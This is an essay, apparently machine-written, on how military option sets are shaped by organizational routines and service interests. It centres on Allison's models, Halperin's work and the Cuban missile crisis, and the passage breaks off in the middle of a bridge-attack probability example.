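# Where military options come from: routines, service interests and the tendencies of AI planners

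## What a military option is and who writes it

A military option is a way of using force, or some other means, that a staff has described in enough detail for a leader to order it. Officers usually call it a course of action. The staff are the officers who gather information, write plans and present options to a commander or political leader. The options they present at one time form an option set, which is usually short. A president can reject them all or ask for more, but presidents seldom write their own.

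In the 1960s, political scientists began to study where these lists of options come from. Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, the two writers most closely associated with the question, argued that the lists reflect the routines, existing plans and interests of military organizations more than an open search for the best course. Allison tested the argument on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a case that critics still return to.

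### What a leader needs before giving the order

The idea of blockading Cuba becomes a military option only once somebody decides which forces will act, against which targets, starting when, and with what expected result. In 1962 ExComm, the group of advisers President Kennedy convened during the missile crisis, distinguished three grades of blockade and left the rest to the Navy. According to *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), the narrowest would stop only offensive weapons, the next all armaments, and the widest all strategic goods, including petroleum. Under the Navy's plan, American ships would signal each approaching vessel to stop for boarding and inspection. If the vessel did not respond, they would fire a shot across its bow, and then one into its rudder to cripple it without sinking it.

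On Sunday, 21 October, Kennedy first heard how the blockade would work, at the same meeting that ratified the decision to have one. Allison describes this as the general pattern of the crisis, in which the leaders' discussions produced broad outlines and the organization that would have to do the work filled in the details. So the people who name an option may not be the ones who write the plan a leader actually orders.

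### From a plan on file to a briefing

Most military options start as plans written before the crisis. Military commands keep contingency plans for events that may never happen, such as an attack on an ally. When one of those events looks likely, a staff takes the closest plan, adjusts it to the news and the commander's guidance, and develops some variants. The heads of the services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and other branches, each with its own budget, careers and missions) add their advice. In the United States, these officers and their chairman form the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who advise the president and the secretary of defense. The political leader then gets a briefing that is much shorter than the plan. Allison observes that political leaders do not normally examine detailed war plans.

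American doctrine now treats writing options as a separate duty. Older doctrine concentrated on operational planning, which covers campaigns and sits below national strategy, and left a gap in options for national leaders, according to NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University. The 2017 revision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, formally closed this gap by requiring multiple feasible options from the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. The revision also made two smaller changes that affect where options come from. The Joint Chiefs dropped the separate terms for peacetime and crisis planning, reasoning that both use the same process, and classed contingency plans as offshoots of the campaign plans that a command is already carrying out.

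In October 2026, for example, Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, wrote plans to resume and intensify strikes on Iran and sent them to the White House. On 29 October its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, briefed President Trump in person on the options, with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary present, according to Al-Monitor's *CENTCOM chief briefs Trump on Iran strike options* (2026). Cooper had also briefed members of Congress, one of whom, Senator Chris Murphy, called Central Command's plan "insane".

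Staffs screen their own work before a briefing. Planners in the Sri Lanka Navy develop several courses of action and check each for suitability, feasibility, acceptability, distinguishability and completeness. Roughly, they check whether it would accomplish the mission, whether the available forces can do it, whether the result would justify the likely losses, whether it really differs from the others, and whether it covers who does what, when and where. They then play each one out against selected enemy moves. US planners use much the same criteria. These tests are sensible and catch bad plans, but they do little to widen the search. A staff could write three air campaigns of different sizes, against different targets, and all three might pass even though nobody had considered a blockade or a trade.

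### Open search as the benchmark

To judge whether routines or service interests have narrowed a set of options, an analyst needs to know what the set would look like if neither had. The analyst can find this out through open search, which involves starting from the goal and considering any way to reach it, whether or not a plan for it exists.

The nearest thing in the literature is what Allison called Model I, the rational policy model. An analyst who uses it treats the nation as one actor, with one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and one estimate of what follows from each. The actor compares the alternatives and picks the one whose consequences rank highest. In the usual notation of decision theory, the value of an option *a* is

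V(*a*) = Σ p(*c* | *a*) × u(*c*)

where *c* runs over the possible consequences, p(*c* | *a*) is the probability of each consequence if the leader orders *a*, and u(*c*) is how much the actor values it. The rational choice is the option with the largest V. Raise an option's costs, or lower its chance of success, and the actor becomes less likely to choose it.

Analysts mostly apply this reasoning in reverse, starting with what a nation did and looking for the goal that would have made it the best means. Allison's example is Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush's work on why Moscow put missiles in Cuba. They rejected the idea that the Soviets were merely probing American intentions, because a probe would not have needed the costlier and more visible intermediate-range missiles that the Soviets were installing alongside the medium-range ones.

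Model I is incomplete for this report because its formula ranks the options in a set without explaining how they got there. Allison wrote only that courses of action "relevant to a strategic problem" make up the range of alternatives, so an actor could choose flawlessly from a bad list and still satisfy the model. Open search adds the requirement that the list come from a survey of every means. Accounts of the missile crisis often assume that this happened. Kennedy told ExComm to make a "prompt and intense survey of the dangers and all possible courses of action", and in the Model I account its members did so.

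### Why nobody searches that way

*Bounded Rationality*, Gregory Wheeler's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that perfect rationality requires complete information about the available options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve what is usually a very hard optimization problem. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, thought that no real person meets these conditions. One of his examples was chess, where the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, but working out the best move exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. There is little reason to expect everyday problems to be easier.

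Simon called the alternative bounded rationality, meaning choice that fits the information and computing power people actually have. His best-known account of how it works is satisficing, in which the chooser sets a threshold for a good-enough result, looks at options as they come up, and takes one that meets the threshold. *Bounded Rationality*, a short unsigned entry on Simon's 1955 article, gives the example of a shopper who finds a brand of jam that meets her standards and buys it every month without ever going through the rest of the shelf.

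A satisficer shopping for jam takes the first good one she finds, so her choice depends on where she starts looking, and she may miss a better one nearby. Her starting point wouldn't matter if she tried every jam, as a maximizer does. Similarly, if a military staff starts from the plans on file and stops when it has an acceptable option, those plans will strongly influence which options the leader sees.

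*Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) recounts five ways in which Simon said organizations influence their members: dividing up the work, setting standard practices, passing decisions down, running channels of communication, and training people. Each of these helps an organization act on problems too large for one person, but also affects which possibilities its members notice.

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked in the same circle at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, applied the argument to business firms in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a firm has no single ranking of outcomes to maximize. Its departments want different things, and it attends to their goals one after another without ever fully reconciling them. It searches when something has gone wrong, rather than scanning the world for opportunities, and it looks first close to the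 trouble and then close to what it already does. Allison acknowledged a considerable debt to Simon, Cyert and March, and applied their ideas to governments.

Some economists think this gives up on maximizing too soon. Searching takes time and effort, so a sensible chooser will stop before seeing everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites George Stigler and Kenneth Arrow, among others, for the view that bounded choosers are maximizers once the analyst counts all their constraints. This is a fair point, and it means that a short list is not by itself evidence of a poor search. A president with a week to decide should not want forty options. It also makes the rival explanations harder to separate, because a rehearsed plan is quicker to prepare and more likely to work, so someone trying to save time and effort would favor it too. The useful evidence is whether anyone looked for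 a particular missing option, how much time and effort looking would have taken, and who decided against it.

### Three models and a chessboard

Allison introduced the models by asking readers to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Most people would assume that one player is moving the pieces according to a plan to win, which is the assumption of Model I.

Model II, the organizational-process account, treats government action as the output of organizations following established procedures. If government action were a series of chess games, an observer might begin to suspect after several of them that loosely allied organizations each controlled some of the pieces and moved them by fixed routines. A leader can choose among the actions these organizations have prepared and make small changes to them, but cannot easily get something entirely new at short notice.

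Model III, the bureaucratic-politics account, treats government action as the result of bargaining among officials whose positions give them different interests and different views of the problem. The result may be something none of them intended. Similarly, an observer of some chess games would infer that several players with different aims share power over the pieces and bargain over each move. Black might lose a knight for no gain to the team, while the black rook becomes the main guardian of that side of the board.

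Allison drew the 1968 paper from his Harvard doctoral dissertation and prepared it for that year's meeting of the American Political Science Association. A shorter version appeared in the association's journal in 1969 and a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. For the second edition (1999), Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow reworked the history with new material from Soviet and American archives and renamed Model II "organizational behavior". Model III had already become "governmental politics" in the 1971 book.

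Halperin came to the subject partly through working in government. He taught at Harvard, served in the Defense Department in the later 1960s and spent part of 1969 on the staff of the National Security Council. He and Allison published a joint version of the bureaucratic-politics account in a 1972 article. Halperin's 1974 book, *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, covers what the military services want for themselves much more fully than Allison's book does.

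Allison was modest about what the first versions had established. In 1968 he wrote that his propositions about organizations were tendencies that hold "more or less". In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), he added that his three accounts of the blockade mainly generated hypotheses and did little to test them. Later writers have sometimes cited the accounts as though they were conclusive.

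### The crisis of October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in western Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and assembled a group of advisers, known as ExComm, the same day. Over the next week they considered six kinds of response: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure on Moscow, a secret approach to the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a naval blockade. Discussion soon narrowed to the last two. Kennedy chose the blockade, which the administration called a quarantine. He announced it on television on the evening of 22 October, and it began on the morning of 24 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately assured the Soviets that American Jupiter missiles would leave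 Turkey. He later put the odds of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even".

The six kinds of response, from inaction to invasion, may well have come from a fairly open search, but the armed services shaped the details of the military ones. The invasion had a ready model in a long-scheduled Navy exercise in which Marines were to land on the island of Vieques and "liberate" it. The Air Force worked out the air strike, which came back much larger than several ExComm members had in mind, and the Navy worked out the blockade. One participant recalled that secrecy had cut the members off from staff support, which must have made them more dependent on the services for detail. Kennedy had asked for all possible courses of action, so why were these options on the list and others not?

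## Options as outputs of existing routines

In Model II, the organizational-process account, Allison argued that the services offered what they had already learned to do. He called a government's organizations "semi-feudal", and in 1968 he wrote that leaders could disturb them but "not substantially control" them. He and Zelikow softened this in the 1999 edition of the book, writing that leaders "rarely precisely control" what the organizations do, a passage quoted in Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*. The concession matters because a president without precise control might still get a new option out of a service.

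The account can work even if every officer wants what the president wants, because the limits come from what people have practiced and where they look for ideas. Allison did not always keep to this. Bendor and Hammond pointed out in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that he also wrote of "parochial priorities" and organizational "imperialism", which leaves readers unsure whether the organizations in Model II share goals or compete. Distinguishing routines from interests is useful because they call for different remedies. Asking for an option may be enough if the staff overlooked it, but a staff that dislikes the option may respond with reasons against it.

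### Procedures, programs and repertoires

The smallest unit in the account is the standard operating procedure, a fixed rule by which an organization handles a recurring task. These rules are usually simple because many people have to learn them quickly and apply them without argument. The Navy's steps for stopping a ship, from the first signal to the shot at the rudder, are an example. During the blockade, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara went to the Navy's command center and asked Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. According to Allison, Anderson waved the manual of Navy regulations in McNamara's face and shouted, "It's all in there."

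Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) define an organizational routine as a recurring pattern of behavior in which several members carry out the organization's tasks. By that definition, a procedure in a manual is not a routine if nobody has ever practiced it.

Actions that involve hundreds of people need clusters of procedures that those people have rehearsed together. Allison called such a cluster a program, in both the theatrical and the computing sense, because people have learned their parts and a trigger starts the sequence. An organization's repertoire is its list of programs for one kind of activity, such as fighting.

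He compared this to an American football team. Once the ball is in play, eleven players cannot each do what seems best, and they can't wait for the quarterback to tell each of them what to do. So the quarterback calls a play they all know. He can call any play in the book, but one he makes up on the field will probably go badly.

Allison thought that an organization always has a short repertoire of programs and cannot change a program much in the middle of a situation. The more complex the action, and the more people it needs, the more he expected existing programs to explain what happens. Since nobody designed these programs for the problem at hand, a leader can at best choose the one that fits it most closely.

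He acknowledged that, with the same people, time and money, an organization that follows suitable procedures will do better on average than one that treats every case afresh. But it tends to handle unusual cases slowly or badly, and a crisis serious enough to occupy a president for a week is likely to be unusual.

### What routines settle before a leader chooses

China's leaders decided to enter the Korean War in 1950, but the action consisted of privates obeying lieutenants, who obeyed captains, all moving and firing as the Chinese army had trained them. The leaders had this option only because they already had a trained and equipped army that could reach North Korea. Allison wrote that existing equipment, people and routines "exhaust the range of buttons which leaders can push", and that leaders don't always realize this.

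Routines also affect when a problem reaches a leader. On 12 September 1962 a CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile. Agents' reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and this one arrived on 21 September. Two days earlier, the government's highest intelligence board had concluded that Moscow would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The committee that approved U-2 flights had also steered them away from the western end of the island, where new antiaircraft missiles were nearly ready to fire, and no U-2 flew there between 5 September and 14 October.

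Allison reckoned that with a flight over the right area on 1 October, the leaders would have learned of the missiles two weeks sooner. Kennedy said that if the photographs had come a week later, he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently. The time available for thinking limits how many options anyone can examine, and in this case it depended on how agents passed on reports and how a committee scheduled flights. Allison thought the estimate of 19 September was reasonable given the information its writers had, and that getting the agent's report to Washington faster would have put the agents in more danger, so he did not regard the delay as incompetence.

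### Where a staff looks when no program fits

When nothing in its repertoire fits the problem, the organization searches for a solution. Allison called this search problem-directed and expected it to follow the pattern Cyert and March had described for firms, first near the symptom and then near the current course of action.

If enemy aircraft keep sinking the supply ships bound for an island garrison, a staff that searches near the symptom will propose more escorts and better antiaircraft guns. If those are not enough, it will look near the current alternative and propose sending the same convoys by night or by another route. An open search would start from the garrison's purpose and might lead someone to ask whether the island is worth holding or whether an agreement with the enemy could protect it. Those questions are further from both the sinking ships and the convoy plan, so a problem-directed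 search may stop before it reaches them. Allison added that people's training, experience and expectations bias where they look, as does the way information reaches them.

He also thought that organizations avoid uncertainty. He wrote that they arrange matters so that they don't have to work out how likely various futures are. Agencies within a government agree on budget shares and areas of responsibility, so that none has to guess what the others will do. Allies sign treaties. Even enemies settle into conventions, such as the rules Kennedy meant when he spoke of "the precarious status quo" during the missile crisis. For the uncertainty that remains, an organization picks a few standard scenarios and prepares for those.

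Allison's example is Tactical Air Command, the part of the US Air Force that operated fighters and other aircraft in a theater of war. Its standard scenario was combat with enemy aircraft, so it acquired planes and trained pilots for that. In Vietnam the more likely need was close support, which means attacking enemy troops near one's own. Allison writes that this had "little impact on the scenario". He also mentions that organizations devise internal scores to measure how well they have prepared for their scenarios. A command could improve its scores every year without getting better at supporting troops on the ground.

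The example is a good illustration but weak evidence, since Allison cited no source for it and confirming it would require the command's own training records. His general claim is also too strong, because military planners routinely estimate loss rates and hit rates. The claim is more plausible if it is limited to which wars an organization prepares for, since those odds are much harder to estimate and the choice leads to a large investment.

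Allison expected organizations to learn slowly, by stretching existing routines to cover new cases. In March 1940 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked for a branch within Army intelligence that would evaluate information. The intelligence staff grew, but most of the new people went into its existing work against spies and subversion, which was still almost its only concern at the end of 1941.

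Faster change usually takes an undeniable disaster, after which outsiders demand reform, insiders resist less, and some key posts go to people committed to change. Unusually large or small budgets can also bring change, according to Penn State World Campus' *Cuban Missile Crisis Essence of Decision discussion*, a set of course notes on the book. None of these helps much when a president needs a new option within days.

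### The argument from repertoire to option set

Put in order, these ideas make an argument about the options that leaders see:

1. Complex action by large numbers of people needs rehearsal.
2. An organization can keep only a few programs rehearsed.
3. It designed those programs for scenarios that it had chosen in advance.
4. Leaders can order only what exists.

The option set is therefore largely fixed before the crisis begins. According to the notes from Penn State World Campus, the book concludes that the alternatives are "severely limited in both number and character".

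The need for rehearsal, which concerns physical capability, is the best-supported of these premises. Allison cites the Philippines in December 1941. After the war warning of 27 November, General Douglas MacArthur, the commander there, ordered his heavy bombers moved to a safer field. The move was still unfinished when the Japanese attacked, even though the defenders had nine hours' warning of the attack itself. They had no practiced way of responding to a sudden air attack, so the warning helped them little. Allison argues that this happened because the Army had gone on doing what it knew how to do, which was reinforcing the island.

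Physical limits also keep repertoires short. Crews have limited hours to train, and practicing one thing takes time and fuel from another. The choice of scenarios begins as a judgment or habit that could have been different, but within a few years it becomes a physical limit too, because the military then has particular aircraft and skills that no president can replace in a week. Allison reads Russia's mobilization in 1914 as another example, because the tsar's army had no working program for mobilizing only in part.

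"Leaders can order only what exists" can mean two things. If it means that leaders can use only the ships, aircraft and trained people they have, it is close to a truism. If it means that they can order only what a staff has already written up, it is false in general, because a staff can often write a new plan for existing forces in a few days. Existing forces could therefore carry out many options that nobody has worked out yet. The small air strike that several ExCom members wanted was one of these during the first week of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

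To conclude that the option set is largely fixed, Allison therefore also has to assume that staffs search close to the plans and practices they already have. That is a habit, and a leader can do something about it within days by asking for a particular option, giving the problem to a second staff or bringing in outsiders. When an option was missing from a leader's list, the physical premises explain the gap only if the available forces could not have carried it out, given what they had practiced. If they could have, the next question is whether anyone looked for it.

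### Predicting tomorrow from today

Allison turned the account into a rule of inference. If a nation does something today, its organizations must have been doing something only slightly different yesterday, or at least have had routines for doing it. In his shorthand, behavior at time *t* − 1 best explains behavior at *t*, which in turn best predicts behavior at *t* + 1.

He illustrated the rule with Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning and a report that Japan had changed its codes. He knew that Japanese embassies had orders to destroy their code machines and secret papers, and the FBI had told him that the local Japanese consul was burning documents. An analyst who assumed that Kimmel was rational and honest would have expected the fleet to be out of the harbor, aircraft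 to be patrolling around the island, the emergency warning center to be fully staffed, and the Navy to have notified the Army under their joint defense plan. All four predictions would have been wrong, because on 7 December the Navy did what it had done on 6 December, which was barely different from what it had done on the 5th.

The case is striking partly because of hindsight, since a list of warnings compiled afterward leaves out everything else Kimmel was reading. It also shows that the rule has a stricter and a looser version. The stricter version is that tomorrow will look like today. Anyone who had applied it to Japan's navy on 6 December would have predicted another day of peace with the United States. The looser version requires only that an organization have a program for what it does, and the attack easily fits it because the Japanese carrier crews had trained for it. This version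 is much less likely to be wrong, but it is also much less useful for prediction, because armed forces have programs for many things they never do.

Evidence against the rule would include a large action that an organization carried out well at a few days' notice without having rehearsed anything like it, or a leader who got a service to redesign a program in the middle of a crisis. For option sets, the most damaging evidence would be staffs that regularly offered, unprompted, workable options very different from any plan on file. A single exception would not settle much, because the rule describes a tendency. Allison compared organizations with solids, which tend to expand when heated, although some don't. A bigger difficulty is that he gave no measure of a "marginal" change, so a defender of the rule can call almost any change marginal.

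Allison himself tried to account for one apparent exception. On 23 October 1962 the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested intercepting Soviet ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Kennedy agreed and gave the order, and according to memoirs of his administration, he prevailed over the Navy's protests. If so, a president had changed an important part of a program in a day. Allison doubted this account. The Defense Department had stated that sailors from the destroyer *John R. Pierce* boarded a freighter, the *Marcula*, 180 miles northeast of Nassau. From this he calculated that the destroyer must have been on the Navy's original line, which ran 500 miles out from the eastern tip of Cuba.

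This inference is clever, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about organizations, and Allison called his own version of events "somewhat speculative". The preface to the second edition of *Essence of Decision* also concedes that newer evidence had shown that several of the first edition's explanations were wrong.

### Simple rules and complicated behavior

Bendor and Hammond's main objection to Allison's Model II is that organizations may well run on simple rules without behaving in simple or predictable ways. They called the model's conclusion that simple rules lead to simple behavior "almost surely wrong".

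They used Allison's own chessboard image to argue against him, concluding that chess sets a lower bound on how complicated a clash between two governments could be. Chess has six kinds of piece, each of which moves in only a few ways, on a board of 64 squares, yet a common estimate of the number of possible games is about 10^120. A navy has more than six kinds of piece, a destroyer has more procedures than a queen has moves, and a sea is more varied than a chessboard.

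Even one rule can be enough. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply

*x*(next) = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293 and so on. These values look random, although the rule involves no chance and each value depends only on the one before. The equation is an illustration rather than a model of a navy, but it shows that a decision-maker who always works from the previous decision by a fixed rule can still be very hard to predict.

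Two of their more ordinary examples are stronger objections to the rule of inference. A disaster relief agency may have a routine for everything, but what it does today depends on whether there was an earthquake, so what it did yesterday is a poor guide. Judges work from written rules and precedents, but a lawyer who knows every precedent may be unable to predict which one a judge will apply. Similarly, an observer could know a service's entire manual and still be unable to predict what the service will do, because the manual covers many situations and some of its rules conflict.

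The objection's effect on the claim about option sets is less clear, because the repertoire still limits the options in one sense. There may be 10^120 games of chess, but a rook doesn't move diagonally in any of them. Similarly, a force that has never practiced landing on a beach will not acquire the skill by combining things it can already do.

The boundary can contain many possibilities. If a government has ten military programs and can use any combination of them, it has 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, combinations, even before counting differences in order, timing or targets. If the president then sees three options, a shortage of programs can't be the reason. Perhaps most of the combinations would fail in practice, which would be a limit on capability. Allison did expect projects to go wrong when several organizations had to act together with great precision. Or perhaps the staff considered only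 a few of the combinations, which would be a habit of search. The chess example therefore doesn't undermine the physical premises, but it makes the argument depend much more on the premise about search.

Bendor and Hammond showed, in a theoretical argument, that simple rules need not produce a short and predictable list of options. They did not claim that any particular agency follows the rules in their examples. Case studies are needed to find out whether military staffs produce such a list anyway.

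### What routines make possible

Allison drew on Simon's work but judged routines differently. Simon wrote in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that habit lets people handle familiar situations without thinking them through again, which frees their attention for new ones. Allison used the example of a football team to explain why players can't improvise. Simon had also used a football team, along with an army battalion and a fire company, to explain how trained people can react at once when a situation changes rapidly.

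Bendor and Hammond trace the disagreement to what each man was comparing organizations with. Simon started from a lone individual, who has little time and can't know much, so organizations looked impressive by comparison. *Essence of Decision* starts from the perfectly rational actor of Model I, which makes any real organization look clumsy. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have gathered intelligence on Cuba, run a blockade or conveyed Kennedy's message to the world if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot. It would surely have done very badly.

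This criticism is fair, and Allison seems to have accepted much of it. The preface to the second edition of *Essence of Decision* credits critics with helping to improve the models, and says that organizations "first enlarge and then constrain capabilities". A set of options is more usefully compared with what the same staff would have produced in the same few days if someone had told it to look more widely. Neither a perfect reasoner nor one person working alone is quite the right baseline, because a president can't replace the staff with the first and wouldn't replace it with the second.

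### Independent search

Organizations can also search better than the people in them. A person can attend to only one part of a problem at a time, whereas an organization can assign different parts to different people, who can then become expert in them. Bendor and Hammond quote the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross on how a species so prone to errors of judgment got to the moon. Part of their answer was that no single person had to solve every problem, and that the engineers relied on formal methods at work even if they chose their own cars on casual advice.

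Several teams can also work on the same part. When the Navy was developing its Polaris missile, it had more than one team work separately on a key component, so that at least one version would probably be ready on time. Suppose that there are *n* teams, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that the success of one has no bearing on the success of the others. The chance that every team fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

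1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of five teams has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.83. Five mediocre teams can thus make a fairly reliable organization. Each additional team raises the chance of at least one success by less than the one before. That chance is 0.51 with two teams, about 0.66 with three and about 0.97 with ten.

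The same reasoning could apply to a search for options. If one staff has a 0.3 chance of noticing a good alternative to the plan on file, five independent staffs have about a 0.83 chance that at least one of them will notice it. But staffs that start from the same contingency plan, learned the same doctrine and rely on the same intelligence will tend to miss the same things. If all five always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 0.3. If they are equally likely to share a blind spot in this way or to work independently, the chance is about 0.57. A leader who wants more options should therefore care at least as much about how different the staffs are as about how many there are.

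Bendor and Hammond's remarks on professions suggest that an organization can get new ideas by employing people with different training, even if none of them is a genius. When environmental analysts joined the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other water projects, they asked questions that were standard in their own field but seemed alien to the engineers.

There are two problems with applying the Polaris example to military options. First, the Navy could test whether a missile component worked, but nobody can test an option for Cuba beforehand, and an officer higher up may discard the best idea before the president hears of it. Second, governments often don't search in this way. In October 1962 ExCom left the air strike to the Air Force and the blockade to the Navy, so only one organization worked out each option.

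### What survives of the account

The claims about physical capability hold up best, and Bendor and Hammond's objections hardly affect them. For the first days or weeks of a crisis, leaders have to work with the forces they already have, and those forces will do best what they have practiced. This constraint is often enough to explain why an attractive idea was never a real option. Practiced routines also explain many details of an operation. Details that look like subtle signals from a government may only be the result of a unit following its manual, and Allison was right to warn analysts against reading too much into them.

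The rule of inference still works as a first guess. It is useful for budgets, training and the details of execution, where people mostly carry on as before. But it is a poor guide to which options a staff will put forward, because the staff's programs can combine in many ways and depend on outside events.

The repertoire limits which options are workable, but there may be hundreds within those limits, so it is too strong to conclude that the option set is largely fixed before a crisis. A staff may present only three options because it had no time to study more, or because it looked only at options close to the plans on file. The best evidence for habit would be a missing option that used existing forces and that somebody worked out within days once a leader insisted on it, because neither capability nor time could then explain why it was left out.

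## Options as products of service interests and bargaining

A staff can also leave out an option because it doesn't want the leader to choose it. An Air Force planner who never mentions a blockade may not have thought of one, or may have left it out because the Navy would run it. The president can't tell which from the list of options. Allison and Halperin believed that options are left out for both reasons.

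### What counts as an organizational interest

An organizational interest is something that an organization's leaders and career members pursue on its behalf, such as money, personnel, missions or freedom from outside control. The test is whether the organization would gain even if the country did not. For example, winning a war mainly with bombers achieves a national goal but also benefits the bomber force.

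Gelb and Halperin's *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (1972) distinguishes the organizational, personal and domestic political interests that officials pursue from "their own beliefs about what is right", which they also pursue. Gelb had also worked in the Pentagon, and Time's *The Rules of the Game* reported that the two men had reached similar conclusions separately. The second edition of Halperin's book, Halperin, Clapp and Kanter's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (2006), keeps the same distinction, with separate chapters on national security, organizational and presidential interests before it turns to the stands that officials take.

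Suppose Navy planners have orders to retake an island, and their list of options omits a parachute landing by the Army. If they have only ever planned landings from the sea, the cause is routine. If an admiral hopes that commanding the operation will earn him a fourth star, the cause is personal ambition, which the Navy has no reason to share if another admiral would do the job as well. If the planners studied a parachute landing and concluded that too many soldiers would die, the cause is a professional belief. They may instead worry that if paratroopers can take islands, Congress will wonder why it pays for the Marines, and of these four causes only this one is an organizational interest.

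Different things would change the planners' minds in each case. Planners who never thought of the landing will add it if asked, and planners who doubt it will add it given good evidence that losses would be low. The admiral would stop minding if he got his star some other way. If the planners are protecting the Marines, none of these things will help, but a firm promise that the Marine budget doesn't depend on the island might. An organizational interest has shaped a list of options if the list would have been different, with the same forces, training and evidence, had the organization stood to gain or lose something else.

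These causes are hard to separate in real careers. Allison wrote that promotion in the Air Force depended on years of distinguished service to its mission. Officers trained in flying, worked with other fliers, and received information that focused on enemy aircraft and American aircraft design. He thought this made the service's continual search for new manned bombers predictable. Even if an officer with twenty years of such experience sincerely recommends bombing, the Air Force's interests may have influenced him, since it recruited, taught and promoted him. But advice that suits a service may also be right.

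### What the services want

Halperin's central idea was organizational essence, the view held by an organization's dominant group of what its missions and capabilities should be. In the Air Force of the 1950s and 1960s, the dominant officers had made their careers in bombers. As Halperin described them, they thought the service existed to fly manned aircraft deep into enemy territory, and they cared much less about carrying the Army's troops or supporting them in battle. Navy officers agreed that their job was to control the seas with combat ships, but aviators, submariners and surface officers disagreed over which ships mattered most, and few wanted to spend money on transports. Army officers saw their job as ground combat by regular infantry, armor and artillery, and treated special forces and advising foreign armies as secondary.

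The other interests on Halperin's list mostly protect the essence. Roles and missions are the tasks that belong to one service rather than another. Autonomy is control over one's own people, money and operations, and Halperin thought a service would often prefer a smaller budget it controlled to a larger one under outside supervision. Morale depends on whether members believe their work matters and they have a future in it, so a service will defend the jobs that lead to promotion. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner 1972), a critical review of this school, gives nearly the same list: budget, autonomy, morale and scope.

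Penn State World Campus summarizes Allison's book as saying that most organizations define their health as growth in budget, manpower and territory. Halperin's account sometimes predicts the opposite. If Congress offered the Army money for a large permanent corps of advisers to foreign armies, the Army would accept if it wanted growth, but would hesitate if it put its essence first, because the corps would draw good officers away from combat units. An option can therefore be bad for a service even when it would bring more work.

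Allison expressed interests as troubles to avoid. He listed eight for the Air Force:

1. a budget that grows by less than the usual increment;
2. a workforce that grows by less than the usual increment;
3. a number of pilots that grows by less than the usual increment;
4. a smaller percentage of the military budget;
5. encroachment by other services on its roles and missions;
6. anything less than superiority in the strategic balance with the Soviet Union;
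7. inferiority to any class of enemy aircraft;
8. obsolete equipment.

He used the fourth to explain an Air Force outburst that had puzzled civilians in the office of the secretary of defense. Kennedy's first defense budget gave the service about 4 percent more money, but it protested because its share had fallen. For example, a service that gets $40 of a $100 budget one year and $41.60 of a $110 budget the next has gained 4 percent, but its share has dropped from 40 to about 38 percent.

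Allison cited no documents for the list, and some of the items are hard to tell from national goals. A general who asks for better fighters may just be doing his job, since the country also wants aircraft that can match the enemy's. None of the items concerns a particular crisis, so using the list to explain an option for Cuba requires assuming that Air Force leaders expected their part in the crisis to affect later budgets or missions. They may have, but the connection between a week's advice and the next year's appropriation is remote.

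Allison's best example of a service interest at work during the missile crisis is the dispute over who would fly a U-2 over western Cuba. The committee that approved U-2 flights decided on the mission on 4 October 1962, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. The State Department spent part of that time pressing for something less risky, such as drones. The Defense Department argued that the pilot should be an Air Force officer in uniform because the Soviets might shoot the plane down. The CIA replied that this was intelligence work and that its own U-2s were better at evading missiles. The Air Force won on 9 October. Several intelligence officials believed that an Air Force U-2 then tried the flight and lost engine power. In the end, Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes.

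Allison concluded that "vigorous organizations are imperialistic", and noted that the two agencies had long been fighting over who controlled U-2 intelligence. But both also had reasonable arguments about safety and equipment, and later histories attribute some of the delay to cloud over Cuba. The president probably lost a few days to the dispute, at a time when he had few to spare.

### How an interest reaches the option set

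The simplest way for a service to shape the president's options is through the effort it puts into each one. Turning an idea into an option takes officers' time, and a service tends to spend that time on options in which it has the main part. Nobody has to suppress the others. The favored option acquires maps and timetables, while the others remain a sentence or two, too little for a president to order. Bendor and Hammond made a related point, that subordinates who know more than the president have the most influence when he doesn't realize what he is missing. If they bargained with him openly, he would begin to wonder why. An undeveloped option is much less likely to make him suspicious.

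Interests can also affect how much force planners say an option needs. A bigger operation employs more of a service's units, and a very big one may put the leader off an option that the service dislikes. But large estimates often have an innocent explanation. Suppose that an air force must destroy 20 bridges, and that each attack on a bridge has a 0.7 chance of destroying it, independently of the others. With *n* attacks on each bridge, the chance of destroying all 20 is

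(1 − 0.3^*n*)^20

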